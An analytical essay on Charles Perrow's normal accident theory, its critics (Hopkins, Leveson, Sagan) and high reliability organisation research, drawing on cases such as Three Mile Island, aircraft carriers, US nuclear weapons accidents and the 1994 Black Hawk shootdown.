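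Perrow uses "complex" to describe how a system's parts interact, not how complicated the system is. He says that building F-16 fighter planes is anything but simple, yet he calls it linear. Universities count as complex, although they have few stages of production and little sophisticated technology. Linear and complex systems also differ by degree. Piccard roughly estimates that 99 per cent of interactions are linear in an ordinary system and 90 per cent in a vulnerable one. Nobody measured these percentages, but by these figures the vulnerable system has ten times the share of complex interactions, even though most of its interactions are still linear.

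### Tight and loose coupling

Complexity makes it hard to see what is going wrong, and tight coupling leaves people little time to find out. In a tightly coupled system, people cannot delay the process, the steps must follow a fixed order, and only one method produces the result. There is little slack in supplies, equipment or staff. A loosely coupled system can tolerate delays, because people can change the order of the steps or use another method.

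Steam generators illustrate the difference. Perrow reports that if feedwater stops, the steam generators in the type of reactor used at Three Mile Island may boil dry in two or three minutes, compared with 15 and 30 minutes in two designs by other firms. In the accident, they boiled dry in about a minute and three quarters. The crew found the closed valves after eight minutes, which would have been in time if the generators had taken 15 minutes to boil dry. The design that boiled dry faster had a commercial advantage because the reactor could keep running when the turbine stopped.

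Loose coupling also makes it easier to improvise. In a tightly coupled system, designers have to provide nearly all the spares and buffers beforehand, although even Three Mile Island left some room for improvisation. After the accident, the staff kept coolant moving with two pumps that were not designed to cool the core. One soon failed, but the other ran for days. Perrow adds that designers of loosely coupled systems sometimes count on such improvisation and leave out even obvious safety devices.

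In his 1981 article, Perrow still used "tightly coupled" as another term for "highly interactive". He later described complexity as a feature of an organisation's structure and coupling as a feature of its processes. Separating the two improved the theory, because a system can have one without the other. The separation is not quite complete, however, since he lists a lack of substitutes as a sign of both.

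### A chart of systems

Perrow arranges systems on a chart, with interactions running from linear to complex in one direction and coupling from loose to tight in the other. Four examples fall into its four corners:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dam | Nuclear plant |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly line | University |

A nuclear plant is complex because its subsystems affect one another and its operators have to infer much of what is happening inside the reactor. It is tightly coupled because the core keeps producing heat after a shutdown, whether or not anyone understands the problem.

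A dam is just as tightly coupled, since nobody can isolate a breach or hold back the water once it starts to escape. But its parts have few hidden connections, and an engineer can understand how one failure leads to the next. Perrow therefore calls a dam failure a component failure accident, even if it kills thousands of people. The chart shows how prone systems are to system accidents, not how dangerous they are overall.

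Teachers, students and administrators in a university affect one another in ways that nobody planned, and Perrow says that universities value these surprises. The surprises rarely do much damage, because the university can find a substitute for an absent teacher, students can take most courses in a different order, and a dean can postpone or reverse a bad decision.

An assembly line is linear because a breakdown in the middle will not interact unexpectedly with one near the end. How tightly it is coupled is less clear. Perrow places it on the loose side because manufacturers can usually substitute materials, contract out some of the work or reject faulty products later. But Piccard also uses the assembly line to show that tight coupling can be efficient, since workers must respond quickly to a fault to prevent a long series of defective products. The positions are Perrow's judgments, and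 a system near the middle could reasonably be placed on either side.

Systems can also move on the chart. Perrow says air traffic control became less tightly coupled when better technology allowed controllers to separate aircraft and assign them narrow routes. He considers the jet engine more linear than the piston engine it replaced. In his view, most systems that began as complex and tightly coupled have become less so.

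### The argument for inevitability

Perrow assumes that nothing people design, build and run is perfect. Equipment breaks, procedures contain mistakes and operators slip. Designers respond with alarms, spares and barriers, but they can plan these only for failures they have imagined. In a complex system, two or more failures will occasionally interact in a way that nobody imagined. If the system is also tightly coupled, the disturbance spreads before the operators can work out what is happening. So a system that stays complex and tightly coupled will have such an accident sooner or later.

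The "sooner or later" has a simple mathematical form. If each plant has the same chance p of a system accident every year, and accidents are independent, the chance of at least one in n plant-years is:

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

An industry with 400 plants running for 25 years accumulates 10,000 plant-years. If the chance of an accident is 1 in 10,000 per plant-year, the chance of at least one accident over that period is about 63 per cent. If it is 1 in 1,000 per plant-year, the chance of at least one is over 99.99 per cent. An accident somewhere in the industry can therefore be nearly certain even though most plants never have one.

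But the same arithmetic applies to any accident with a fixed chance, including a component failure accident. Perrow adds the claim that better training and equipment cannot reduce p to zero, because they do not cover every combination. This is plausible, but p could still be very small. If it were 1 in a billion, the same 10,000 plant-years would bring only a 1 in 100,000 chance of an accident, and "inevitable" would have little practical meaning. The conclusion that an accident is inevitable also fails if redesign keeps reducing p over time, as Perrow thinks has happened in many industries.

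US nuclear plants had at least sixteen serious accidents or near accidents before Three Mile Island, and in 1981 Perrow expected about sixteen more in the next 400 plant-years, or one every 25 plant-years. Because he extrapolated this rate from past events that included near accidents, it is not an estimate of how often complexity and tight coupling produce a meltdown.

### Central command or decisions on the spot?

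Perrow also argues that tight coupling and complexity require opposite kinds of organisation. Tightly coupled systems need central command, because failures spread too fast for discussion and only the people at the top can see the state of the whole system. They need to work out responses in advance, and operators need to follow them exactly. In a complex system, the operators closest to the fault need the freedom to investigate and act, because nobody can write a procedure for an interaction that nobody has thought of.

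A dam can rely on central command, and a university can leave most decisions to its departments. A nuclear plant needs both arrangements at once, and Perrow called combining them "difficult, and perhaps impossible". He saw no clear solution short of a massive redesign that would make the plant less efficient.

At Three Mile Island, the operators cut the flow of injected water to avoid overfilling the pressurizer, which was the wrong priority during a leak. After the accident, experts issued new instructions that favoured keeping the water on. According to Perrow, these instructions proved dangerous at another plant several months later, and the experts went back to something closer to the old ones. Each rule suits some emergencies, but operators may have to choose between them before they can tell which kind of emergency they face.

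An organisation might still be able to combine the two. A company could require its crews to follow the rules in known emergencies and let them improvise in unknown ones. But a crew would have to recognise that an emergency was unknown before it could use that freedom. The crew at Three Mile Island sensed that something was unusual, but one supervisor testified that they based each decision on something they knew about.

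### How safety devices add interactions

Safety devices added to prevent accidents can also cause them, because each device is another component that can fail and has to connect to the equipment it protects. The relief valve at Three Mile Island protected the primary loop against too much pressure, but when it stuck open, coolant escaped through it. Perrow also counts the newly installed indicator light among the accident's four main failures. The crew misread the light and would have been better off without it, unless its absence had led them to trust something worse.

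Piccard describes a simpler case, a valve that lets fluid flow from one tank to another but not back. Since the pressure is normally higher in the first tank, the valve may stay open for years. When the flow reverses, dirt or a weak spring may keep the valve from closing, or it may close and then not reopen.

At the Fermi reactor near Detroit, an advisory committee insisted on an extra safety measure, so the builders added pieces of zirconium sheet metal that did not appear on the blueprints. The flow of coolant tore one loose and it blocked the cooling of part of the core, melting some of the fuel. The accident shows how an added part can create a new path to failure, but Perrow classes it as a component failure accident, so it is not evidence that safety devices cause system accidents. Perrow also mentions Chernobyl, where tests of a new safety system helped cause the meltdown.

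People investigate safety devices that contribute to accidents more closely than those that prevent them, so such cases do not show that safety devices do more harm than good. The containment building at Three Mile Island withstood a hydrogen explosion that, by Piccard's account, reached half the building's design pressure. A thick wall has few moving parts and does not depend on signals from other equipment, so it is less likely to create new interactions than an additional valve with its own sensor and controls.

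### How common are system accidents?

The word "normal" has caused some confusion. Perrow uses it to express "an integral characteristic of the system, not a statement of frequency". He compares such accidents to dying, which is normal even though each person does it only once. In 1981 he called normal accidents "infrequent, but far from rare", but in the book he calls them uncommon and even rare.

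Perrow does not claim that most accidents are system accidents. Piccard reports Perrow's estimates for US nuclear plants, which filed roughly 3,000 event reports each year. About 300 of these (10 per cent) were accidents, and the rest were incidents. Perhaps 15 to 30 of the accidents (5 to 10 per cent) were system accidents, or at most one report in a hundred. Most of these were minor events, since Perrow counts damage to a single subsystem as an accident.

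Many famous disasters also fall outside the theory. In *Accidents, Normal*, Perrow says that the Challenger, Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters and the Exxon Valdez oil spill were not true system accidents, because designers, managers and workers had made large, avoidable mistakes. Component failure accidents are far more common, and he attributes many of them to pressure to keep production going, investigations that protect those in charge, and arrangements that let companies pass the cost of accidents on to the public.

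A system accident does not always become a catastrophe. A toxic or explosive release usually kills many people only when other conditions are also present, such as the wrong wind and a crowd nearby that has had no warning. After Bhopal, where a gas leak from a pesticide plant killed thousands, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that could have been as deadly, but the other conditions were missing each time.

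According to Perrow, nobody does anything seriously wrong in a typical system accident. Three Mile Island fits this description poorly, since he writes that people at all levels of the company did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents. He maintains that an accident would eventually have happened even if they had tried hard.

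## Has normal accident theory been tested?

Researchers have seldom tested Perrow's theory statistically. Frederick Wolf did so in *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), 17 years after Perrow's book first appeared, and found very few earlier attempts. Most of the case for the theory still rests on detailed accounts of single accidents. Stronger evidence is hard to get because complexity and coupling have no agreed units, and a claim that an accident will happen "eventually" gives no date by which it should have happened.

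### Circular reasoning

Perrow saw the measurement problem himself. *Moving Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations* (Leveson, Dulac and colleagues, 2009) quotes a footnote to his chart in which he admits that, if air traffic control has few system accidents, he might have assumed that it "must" not be very complex or tightly coupled and then looked for evidence of that. He called this a "possible circularity" and said that others would have to test the scheme on systems he had not included. Until they do, a good match between the chart and the accident record proves little, because he may have relied on that record when he placed systems on the chart.

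Mining shows how much the classification of systems depends on judgement. The chart in *Normal accidents* puts mining with universities, among the complex and loosely coupled systems, but in *Accidents, Normal* Perrow groups it with dams and manufacturing as a linear system.

The choice of cases is also a problem. Perrow complains that when investigators find conditions A and B after an accident, they blame those conditions, and nobody checks the plants that had both and ran without trouble. The same complaint applies to his own book of accidents in complex systems, because readers also need to know about the complex, tightly coupled plants that had no accidents.

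### What would count against the theory?

Suppose an industry runs for 10,000 plant-years without a system accident. If each plant had a 3 in 10,000 chance of an accident each year, a record that clean would occur only about 5 per cent of the time, so the true chance is probably lower. But if the chance were 1 in 100,000, the industry would have a clean record about 90 per cent of the time. A longer clean record would lower the highest plausible chance, but never to zero, so a defender of the theory could always reply that it is too early to tell. The claim that an accident will "eventually" happen can be tested only if someone states a minimum rate in advance.

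Comparisons are more promising. If Perrow is right, plants that are both complex and tightly coupled should have more system accidents per year of operation than other plants with similar hazards. It would count against him if researchers scored the designs before looking at the accident records and then found no such difference, or if system accidents became no rarer after engineers separated a plant's units and gave its operators more time.

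In *Getting to Catastrophe*, Perrow (2012) recalls that in 1984 he expected a major nuclear disaster within a decade. Chernobyl followed in 1986, as he had forecast, but it doesn't support his theory because he does not count it as a normal accident.

The year 2000 was a better test. Many people feared that computers would misread the date and that failures would spread from one system to another. Perrow reports that cash machines, credit card systems and numerous power plants did have failures, but that these stayed isolated. He concluded that "the world is not as tightly coupled as many of us thought". The test was imperfect, since programmers had repaired many systems beforehand and staff were watching for trouble. Still, Perrow narrowed his theory in response. He now thought it suited single systems, such as a plant or an aircraft, which may be only loosely coupled to one another.

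### Wolf's refineries

Oil refineries suit a comparison because many of them do roughly the same job with similar hazards. Wolf's 2001 test was parametric, meaning he compared refineries statistically using numerical measures. Perrow wrote that an earlier paper by Wolf and Berniker measured complexity and coupling effectively, and that it supported and even extended his theory.

A follow-up, *Normal accident theory validated* (Wolf, 2002), examined 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997. It tested whether interactive complexity and a refinery's available resources predicted accidental releases of hazardous substances. Resources stand in for part of coupling, because Perrow counts slack in supplies, equipment and staff as one sign of loose coupling. Managers who cut a refinery's budget may therefore tighten its coupling even if the plant's physical layout stays the same.

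Wolf found a statistically significant relationship between resources and releases (p = .01). If the two were unrelated, chance would produce a relationship at least this strong in about one sample in a hundred. The p-value does not measure the size of the effect.

Wolf's result is evidence because the comparison could have turned out the other way. But a single corroded pipe can cause a release without a system accident, and by Perrow's own account such component failures far outnumber system accidents. The result is therefore much stronger evidence about how reliable the refineries were than about whether unforeseen interactions made the difference.

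Size could also produce a link between complexity and releases. Suppose every processing unit leaks about once every two years, whatever happens in the others. Over five years, a refinery with 10 units will have about 25 leaks and one with 20 units about 50. The larger refinery also has more possible connections between its parts, so it will probably score as more complex, even though no leak involved an interaction. Counting leaks per unit would remove this effect, since both refineries have about 2.5. Age could create a similar problem, because an old refinery may have both corroded pipes and decades of modifications that nobody fully understands.

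Management is the hardest rival explanation to exclude. A company short of money may put off inspecting its pipes, which would cause leaks in a simple plant too. *Resource Availability, Commitment and Environmental Reliability & Safety*, another study of 70 US refineries over the same five years, controlled for complexity and coupling and still found that resources were related to releases, again at p = .01. If its measures of complexity and coupling were good, resources must also affect releases in some other way, probably through maintenance. The study also provides little independent confirmation, because its sample and period match Wolf's.

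Outside refining, John Sammarco of the US National Institute for Occupational Safety and Health tried to measure complexity in computer systems, because computer-related accidents had injured and killed people in mining and other industries. In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems* (2005), he took up the complaint that Perrow's definitions are imprecise and give no criteria for quantifying complexity. In his earlier dissertation, *A Normal Accident Theory-Based Complexity Assessment Methodology for Safety-Related Embedded Computer Systems* (2003), he drew on graph theory, which represents a system as points joined by lines, to measure complexity. An engineer can apply such a measure to a design that has no accident record yet, which avoids the circularity that worried Perrow. Finding out whether systems with high scores go on to have more accidents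 takes a further study.

### Which disasters qualify?

In 2000, a review of Perrow's new edition in *MIT Technology Review* said that Bhopal, Chernobyl, Challenger and the Exxon Valdez had borne out his warnings "perfectly". Perrow counts none of the four as a system accident, because all were avoidable. In 2012 he also excluded BP's oil spill in the Gulf of Mexico and the 2011 Fukushima nuclear accident. Fukushima's operator, TEPCO, had by then admitted that it ignored warnings about earthquakes and tsunamis, evaded regulations and trained its workers poorly. Perrow argues that complexity and coupling aided such disasters but did not cause them.

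He takes a similar view of the 2008 financial crisis. Tight coupling let the failures spread, but risk assessors, government agencies and some large investors had given warnings for years. Firms ignored the warnings because they were making so much money.

Apart from Three Mile Island, the accidents that remain are less famous. They include close calls at other nuclear plants and a number of chemical, aircraft and marine accidents that did damage without becoming catastrophes. Perrow also praises Scott Snook's study of how two US fighters shot down two American helicopters carrying peacekeeping officials over northern Iraq. The weather was clear, the helicopters were following an announced flight plan, and the fighters had flown past once to inspect them. Many small mistakes and false assumptions combined in one sortie out of more than 1,000. Even for this accident, Snook needed individual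 and group explanations as well as Perrow's theory.

In 2012 Perrow defined a normal accident as one "where everyone tries very hard to play safe" but failures still interact unexpectedly. This definition is so strict that it seems to exclude even Three Mile Island, given his low opinion of the company's efforts to play safe. Andrew Hopkins, an Australian sociologist, has also questioned whether Three Mile Island was a normal accident.

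Judging who tried hard is also difficult because people do it after the accident. Perrow himself gives the example of a Union Carbide plant in West Virginia that had a similar but much less deadly leak about eight months after Bhopal. Government inspectors had recently declared the plant very safe. After the leak they returned, called it an accident waiting to happen and fined the company. In 2012 Perrow used the same phrase for Bhopal, Chernobyl and the other disasters he excluded. He has good evidence for some of them, such as TEPCO's admissions, but an investigator who looks long enough will find someone who could have tried harder in almost any accident.

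This sorting partly protects the theory from evidence. If a complex plant has no accident, Perrow can say that it has been lucky so far, and if it has one after careless management, he can set the case aside. But he also excluded cases that he could have used as support, declining to claim Bhopal and Chernobyl as confirmation even though others did so on his behalf. I think this narrowing was honest, but it leaves a theory about a small class of accidents whose boundaries are unclear.

 

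A weaker claim, that complexity and coupling only help other causes produce disasters, would be easier to test. If it is true, the effects of the same careless mistake should spread further in a tightly coupled plant than in a loosely coupled one. Researchers could compare how often minor incidents grow into accidents at each kind of plant, without having to decide whether everyone had tried hard to prevent them.

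### Hopkins on definitions and scope

Hopkins (1999) argues in *The limits of normal accident theory* that the theory applies to only a very small category of accidents, and that its concepts are too poorly defined to determine which accidents those are. He also thinks the theory is wrong in some crucial respects and of very limited use for policy.

The word "unanticipated" shows the trouble with definitions. Many chemical companies carry out hazard and operability studies, in which a team systematically imagines what might go wrong in a plant. Daniel Little's *Safety and accident analysis* (2019), which discusses Hopkins's book on an accident at the Longford gas plant in Australia, reports that the company had done such studies for some risks but not for all. If management skips a study that would have prevented an accident, the accident may count as unanticipated, and so as a system accident,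 although Perrow wants to distinguish system accidents from management failures.

Hopkins also objects to expanding the theory to rescue it. Perrow credits Scott Sagan, who studied the US nuclear defence system, with adding the role of group interests, which made training ineffective and kept organisations from learning from accidents. He also cites Lee Clarke's study of an office building in Binghamton, New York, that was contaminated with dioxins. The accident was a simple component failure, but the organisations involved fought over the cause, the responsibility and the clean-up, and Perrow says that such a group of organisations can have a system accident too. For Hopkins, additions like these replace the theory. If an accident happened because departments protected their own interests, power explains it, and the system's technical design may have little to do with it. Perrow answers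 that risky systems magnify these ordinary failings. This is plausible, but testing it would require a comparison with less risky systems.

Perrow has a better reply on scope and policy. Even a rare kind of accident can matter a great deal if it could kill thousands of people, and his theory does lead to practical advice. For instance, he points out that engineers don't need to put spent nuclear fuel pools on top of a reactor, where a power failure could endanger both. Hopkins's objection still applies to the many disasters that Perrow blames on management, since better regulation might have prevented them without changing the design.

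### Leveson on design

Leveson and colleagues, writing as engineers, first compare Perrow's chart with accident rates. Perrow classes nuclear weapons and aircraft as complex and tightly coupled, yet no nuclear weapon had detonated by accident in more than 60 years, and airliners have very few accidents. Mining, which is lower on the chart, has always been dangerous. They add that many refineries and chemical plants have high accident rates, although Perrow puts manufacturing in the corner he considers safest. This last example fails because his chart lists chemical plants separately, in the corner he considers most accident-prone.

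Perrow can also reply that the chart is about system accidents, and that miners mostly die in component failure accidents. The reply is fair, but it means nobody can test the chart with ordinary accident statistics. Somebody would first have to sort the accidents by cause, and as Leveson and colleagues point out, the two categories differ only in whether people had anticipated the sequence.

In *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011) call Perrow's conclusions "unnecessarily pessimistic". Their main objection is that complexity and coupling belong to particular designs. Perrow places whole industries on his chart, but engineers can usually choose how closely to connect the parts. For example, he lists space missions as tightly coupled, but spacecraft designers favour conservative, loosely coupled designs. Spare components add complexity,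 but some other safety measures do not. Designers can replace a hazardous material with a harmless one, or shape two connectors so that nobody can plug in the wrong cable.

Perrow could accept much of this. He reports that Canada's reactors are more forgiving than American ones but much less efficient, and he recommends redesigning dangerous systems where possible. Leveson and colleagues agree that simpler, more loosely coupled designs are often less efficient. The disagreement is then about whether companies will pay for the safer design, which cannot be determined from the chart. But Perrow has to give up the idea that an accident is inevitable in an industry whatever designs it uses, and say only that it is inevitable in designs that stay complex and tightly coupled.

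Leveson and colleagues also argue that an accident can happen without any part failing. When the Mars Polar Lander descended in 1999, its legs produced a brief false signal as they unfolded, which engineers had expected. The software was written to treat such a signal as a landing, so it shut down the engines and the lander crashed. The legs, software and engines had all worked as specified, but the designers had not accounted for how they would interact.

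Perrow's definition of a system accident requires several failures, so the lander's case seems to fall outside it. His best defence is that he counts design as a component, along with equipment and operators, and the design was faulty. That brings the lander back into the theory, but if every harmful interaction counts as a design failure, then every accident involves a failure by definition, and inspecting the parts for faults will not reveal the danger. The lander's designers could have found the problem without any new science, since the false signal was already known and only its effect on the software had not been examined.

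## Can well-run organisations avoid such accidents?

Leveson and her colleagues wanted engineers to build safer systems, while researchers at the University of California, Berkeley, asked whether people could run the existing ones safely. In *The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization*, Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts (1987) accepted that most organisations doing dangerous work under tight coupling and time pressure will probably fail badly at some point. But they were studying three that rarely did: the electricity grid of Pacific Gas & Electric, air traffic control, and flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers. Such organisations became known as high reliability organisations.

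The carriers looked least likely to succeed. One officer asked the researchers to imagine San Francisco Airport with a single short runway that rocks from side to side. Planes land twice as often as usual, crews refuel them with the engines running, and live bombs lie around the deck. Many of the crew are 20 years old and new to aircraft. Half the officers leave each year, and almost the whole crew changes about every 40 months.

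### How a flight deck stays safe

An aircraft carrier has a steep formal hierarchy, but trouble on the deck can develop too fast for sailors to consult their superiors. Even the lowest-ranking sailor on deck who sees a serious danger must suspend flight operations without asking permission. Superiors may criticise the decision later, but they do not punish a mistaken stop and often praise a correct one in public. In 1991, Todd La Porte and Paula Consolini described the wider pattern, in which orders follow rank in quiet periods, but whoever knows most about a problem makes the decisions when the tempo rises.

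Carriers therefore seem to combine central command with decisions on the spot, which Perrow thought might be impossible. But the sailor's main power is to stop the work, which is usually safe on a flight deck because planes in the air can circle while their fuel lasts. The crew at Three Mile Island had no such option, because the reactor's fuel kept producing heat after the shutdown.

The crew also check one another constantly. A landing plane hooks a cable connected to arresting-gear engines below deck, which absorb the pull. An engine set for too heavy a plane can tear the hook out, and one set for too light a plane can let the plane roll off the deck into the sea. Separate teams in different compartments set four engines by hand, while up to a dozen people listen in for mistakes.

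By April 1987 the USS Enterprise had made 250,000 such landings, which required about a million settings, and no recorded wrong setting had led to the loss of an aircraft. Experienced crew members estimated that the whole fleet had made six or seven serious errors in twenty years, and Rochlin and colleagues used this to estimate a rate of about one in a million settings. At that rate, a ship would have about a 37 per cent chance of making a million settings without a serious error, so the Enterprise may have been no better than the rest of the fleet. Nobody knows how many errors the cross-checks caught, because the Navy did not record wrong settings that someone corrected in time.

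Training also never stops. Nearly everyone aboard is learning one job while teaching another, and newcomers keep questioning routines that a settled crew might take for granted. Such training takes time at sea. When the Navy shortened one carrier's preparation by two weeks to save money, the crew had to finish training during a demanding exercise, and the researchers saw the risks rise.

Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind* reports that the US Navy lost 776 aircraft in 1954 and seven in 2015. These are counts rather than rates, and better organisation is only one possible reason for the fall. After the Second World War the Navy also introduced angled flight decks, lights to guide landing pilots, and radar control of approaches, so design may explain much of the improvement.

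### Five habits

Weick, Sutcliffe and Obstfeld (1999), in *Organizing for High Reliability*, shifted attention from the structure of these organisations to what their members notice and do from moment to moment. Weick and Sutcliffe later recommended five habits to managers:

- Preoccupation with failure: treat small faults and near misses as possible signs of something worse, and reward people for reporting them.
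- Reluctance to simplify: keep looking for other explanations when the first one seems to fit.
- Sensitivity to operations: know what is happening at the front line now.
- Commitment to resilience: practise containing and recovering from errors that get through.
- Deference to expertise: let the person who knows most decide, whatever their rank.

Understanding Society's *High reliability organizations* (2019) points out that someone could score an organisation on these habits before it has a serious failure. That would help with a weakness in the original studies, which chose organisations for their good records and so could not show whether organisations that failed had the same habits.

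The good records also belonged to parts of organisations, and Roberts acknowledges in *Organizing for Reliability* that the units her group studied did not necessarily represent the whole. For example, the Enterprise, the ship with the million good settings, had recently run aground on Bishop Rock, off San Diego, possibly in part because the Navy had combined two exercises into one. Roberts thought the ship's navigation bridge, which kept to more formal rules, would benefit from the flight deck's rule that anyone may call a halt.

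### Sagan's test

The political scientist Scott Sagan, in *The Limits of Safety* (1993), compared the two theories using the record of US nuclear weapons. He first set out what each would lead us to expect. Borrie (2014), in *A Limit to Safety*, reproduces the full comparison, which includes these points:

| | High reliability theory | Normal accident theory |
|---|---|---|
| Safety | Comes first | Competes with other goals |
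| Backups | Make the system safer | Often cause accidents |
| Training | Keeps operations reliable | Cannot cover what nobody has imagined |
| Learning from accidents | Works by trial and error | Suffers from denial and faulty reports |

The case favoured the optimists because the armed forces had money, strict discipline and strong reasons to avoid an accidental nuclear war. No such war had happened, but Sagan also went through formerly classified archives to see how well the safeguards had worked when something went wrong.

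One of his cases comes from the Cuban missile crisis. On 25 October 1962 a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, apparently a bear, and set off the sabotage alarm. Alarms then rang at other bases in the region. The alarm at Volk Field in Wisconsin was wired wrongly and sounded the signal for nuclear-armed fighters to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, because their commanders had told them there would be no drills. An officer drove on to the runway flashing his lights and stopped them.

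Nobody had anticipated this interaction, and the ban on drills, meant to prevent confusion, made the false signal more convincing. But a test of the alarm could have exposed the faulty wiring, so the hazard was knowable.

In 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed near the US base at Thule, Greenland. It was monitoring the base's early-warning radar so that, if contact with Thule was lost, commanders could tell a technical fault from a Soviet attack. The conventional explosives in the bombs went off, but there was no nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that a nuclear explosion could have destroyed the radar as well as the bomber. Commanders would then have seen much the same signs as at the start of a Soviet attack, so a flight meant to guard against false alarms could have caused one.

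Sagan sided with Perrow. In a conference paper, *Limits of safety*, he gives three reasons: backups often introduce hidden common-cause failures, tight coupling spreads a failure quickly, and people protect the interests of their own part of the organisation, which keeps them from learning. Borrie illustrates the third reason with the US Air Force, which in the 1970s resisted extra safety devices for warheads because it preferred to spend its budget on new weapons.

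Sagan thought the armed forces had performed "with more success than we should have reasonably expected". But he wanted the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claimed that nuclear weapons could be managed safely for ever.

 He did, however, want the burden of proof to fall on anyone who claimed that such weapons could be managed safely for ever.

A defender of high reliability theory can read the same near misses as successes, since something stopped each of them, and can say that the officer at Volk Field did what a good deckhand would do. Borrie replies that in many recorded cases, nuclear weapons went unused only because one person trusted their own judgement over what the equipment or the organisation indicated. These cases support high reliability theory if the organisation had trained and encouraged those people to overrule the system, but they support Sagan if those people just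 happened to be sensible and in the right place.

Another explanation for the absence of accidental detonations is engineering. In a paper for the Institute for Security and Technology (2024), Leveson credits simple mechanical safeguards based on isolation, incompatibility and inoperability. Barriers isolate the detonators from stray electricity, the arming signal is unlike anything an accident would produce, and vital parts stop working in a fire before the barriers give way. This explanation fits later weapons better than earlier ones, because engineers developed much of the approach after crashes such as Thule. According to Borrie, when a B-52 broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, in 1961, only a simple low-voltage switch kept one of its bombs from exploding after the other safeguards had failed.

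### How backups can make a system less safe

Sagan developed his doubts about backups in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004), written after the attacks of 11 September 2001, when many experts wanted more guards at nuclear sites. He describes three ways an extra component or person can do harm.

The first is a shared failure that the extra component itself causes. Sagan takes the example of a jet engine that explodes and destroys the others. Let each engine fail with probability q, let a fraction c of failures destroy every other engine, and assume that the plane can fly on one. With n engines, the chance of losing them all is roughly:

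P ≈ ncq + ((1 − c)q)ⁿ

The first term grows with every engine added, while the second shrinks. Sagan assumes for illustration that c is 40 per cent. If q is 1 in 1,000, one engine gives 1,000 losses per million flights, two give about 800, three about 1,200 and four about 1,600, so three engines are more dangerous than one.

A third pump in the earlier example barely helped but did no harm, because the shared cause came from outside and struck equally often however many pumps there were. Each added engine, by contrast, brings its own chance of destroying the others. Real engines are far less destructive than those in Sagan's example, but with q at 1 in 1,000, a third engine still improves safety only if fewer than about one failure in 1,000 destroys the others. Sagan reports that Boeing used this kind of analysis when it chose two engines for the 777.

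People can also do less because they rely on one another, which Sagan calls social shirking. Unlike a spare pump, a guard who knows that five colleagues are watching the fence may watch it less carefully. In Sagan's model, a single guard is 75 per cent effective, and each added guard reduces everyone's effectiveness by 15 percentage points.

Bunn (2004), in *Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job*, shows how much depends on that assumption. He lets each added guard reduce everyone's effectiveness by a fixed proportion instead. If any one guard can stop an attack and the guards act independently, the models give these chances of success:

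| Guards | Sagan's model | 15% proportional loss | 5% proportional loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Bunn finds the proportional version more plausible, since many sites employ far more than six guards. He adds that guards who expect to be outnumbered may run away, so a larger force can make each guard braver. There was no public data on the size of these effects, but the mock attacks that US nuclear sites already staged could have supplied some. Sagan's argument is therefore a good reason to test a larger guard force, but it does not show that a smaller one is safer.

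Finally, a backup can encourage people to take more risk. The night before the space shuttle Challenger's launch in 1986, engineers worried that cold would stiffen a rubber seal in a booster rocket. By Sagan's account, four managers at the company that made the booster dropped their support for a delay after an official reminded them of the second seal behind it. The cold impaired both seals. For the same reason, Sagan warns in *More Will Be Worse* that helping new nuclear states make their weapons safer could backfire if it made them overconfident.

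In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) simulated adding guards to a simple security system, and the results supported two of Sagan's three hypotheses. A simulation can show that these mechanisms would make extra guards backfire, but not how strong the mechanisms are at a real site.

### Two helicopters over Iraq

A backup of this kind failed on 14 April 1994, when two US Air Force F-15 pilots over northern Iraq mistook two US Army Black Hawks for Iraqi Hind helicopters and shot both down, killing all 26 people aboard. Perrow praised Scott Snook for studying this case. The second pilot was supposed to confirm the identification independently. *Redundancy as a Design Principle and an Operating Principle* (Carroll, 2004) recounts that the second pilot could not see clearly and reported only that he saw two helicopters. Each pilot then assumed that the other had identified them correctly.

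But the fighter pilots should have known about the helicopters before they met them. An AWACS aircraft, a flying radar station, was controlling the airspace. The National Interest's *Tragedy* reports that the day's written flight orders gave no details about the helicopters, and the controller did not tell the pilots about them.

Snook, an army officer with a doctorate in organisational behaviour, attributes such gaps to "practical drift", the "slow, steady uncoupling of practice from written procedure". Planners write rules for the whole force, assuming that its units will work closely together. On most days, though, the units hardly affect one another, and each finds that some rules take time without helping its own work. The unit adapts these rules, nothing goes wrong, and the adapted version becomes normal practice.

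In Iraq the plan required fighters to sweep the zone before other aircraft entered, but the Army's helicopters had got used to entering before the sweep. They also used a different radio frequency from the fighters, and the AWACS crew had come to regard helicopters as only partly their responsibility. Each practice made some sense to the people who followed it. When the units finally had to depend on one another, each expected the others to follow rules that those others had stopped following.

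Perrow's chart leaves out Snook's point that the same organisation can be loosely coupled for months and tightly coupled for a few minutes, and that it may spend those months losing the habits it will need in those minutes. The hazard was foreseeable in principle. People in each unit knew how they departed from the plan, but nobody had put their knowledge together, which a joint exercise might have done.

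This is awkward for high reliability theory, because Rochlin and colleagues admired how carrier crews worked out routines on the job and wrote little down. But a flight deck crew works together every day, so a routine that does not fit with other crew members' routines soon causes visible trouble. The helicopters and fighters met too rarely for such mismatches to become visible.

A carrier's crew is also just one part of a larger force. In December 2024 the cruiser USS Gettysburg, which was coordinating air defence for a nearby carrier, shot down a US Navy F/A-18 over the Red Sea. Even faultless work on the flight deck could not have protected the plane from another ship in its group. Maritime Safety Innovation Lab's *Lessons from the Red Sea* (2024) compares the incident with Snook's case.

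### Do the two theories contradict each other?

La Porte, a member of the Berkeley group, objected in 1994 that Sagan had turned the group's work into a straw man. He said the group had described how a few organisations achieved unusually good records, and had not promised that good management could prevent every accident. The two schools are compatible on that reading, since Perrow says that the chance of a system accident never reaches zero and the Berkeley group says that some organisations keep it very low.

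A good safety record cannot show which view is right, because it may be too short. If the chance of an accidental nuclear detonation were 1 per cent each year, there would still have been about a 62 per cent chance of none in the 48 years from 1945 to Sagan's book. The chance of at least one over the next century would be 63 per cent.

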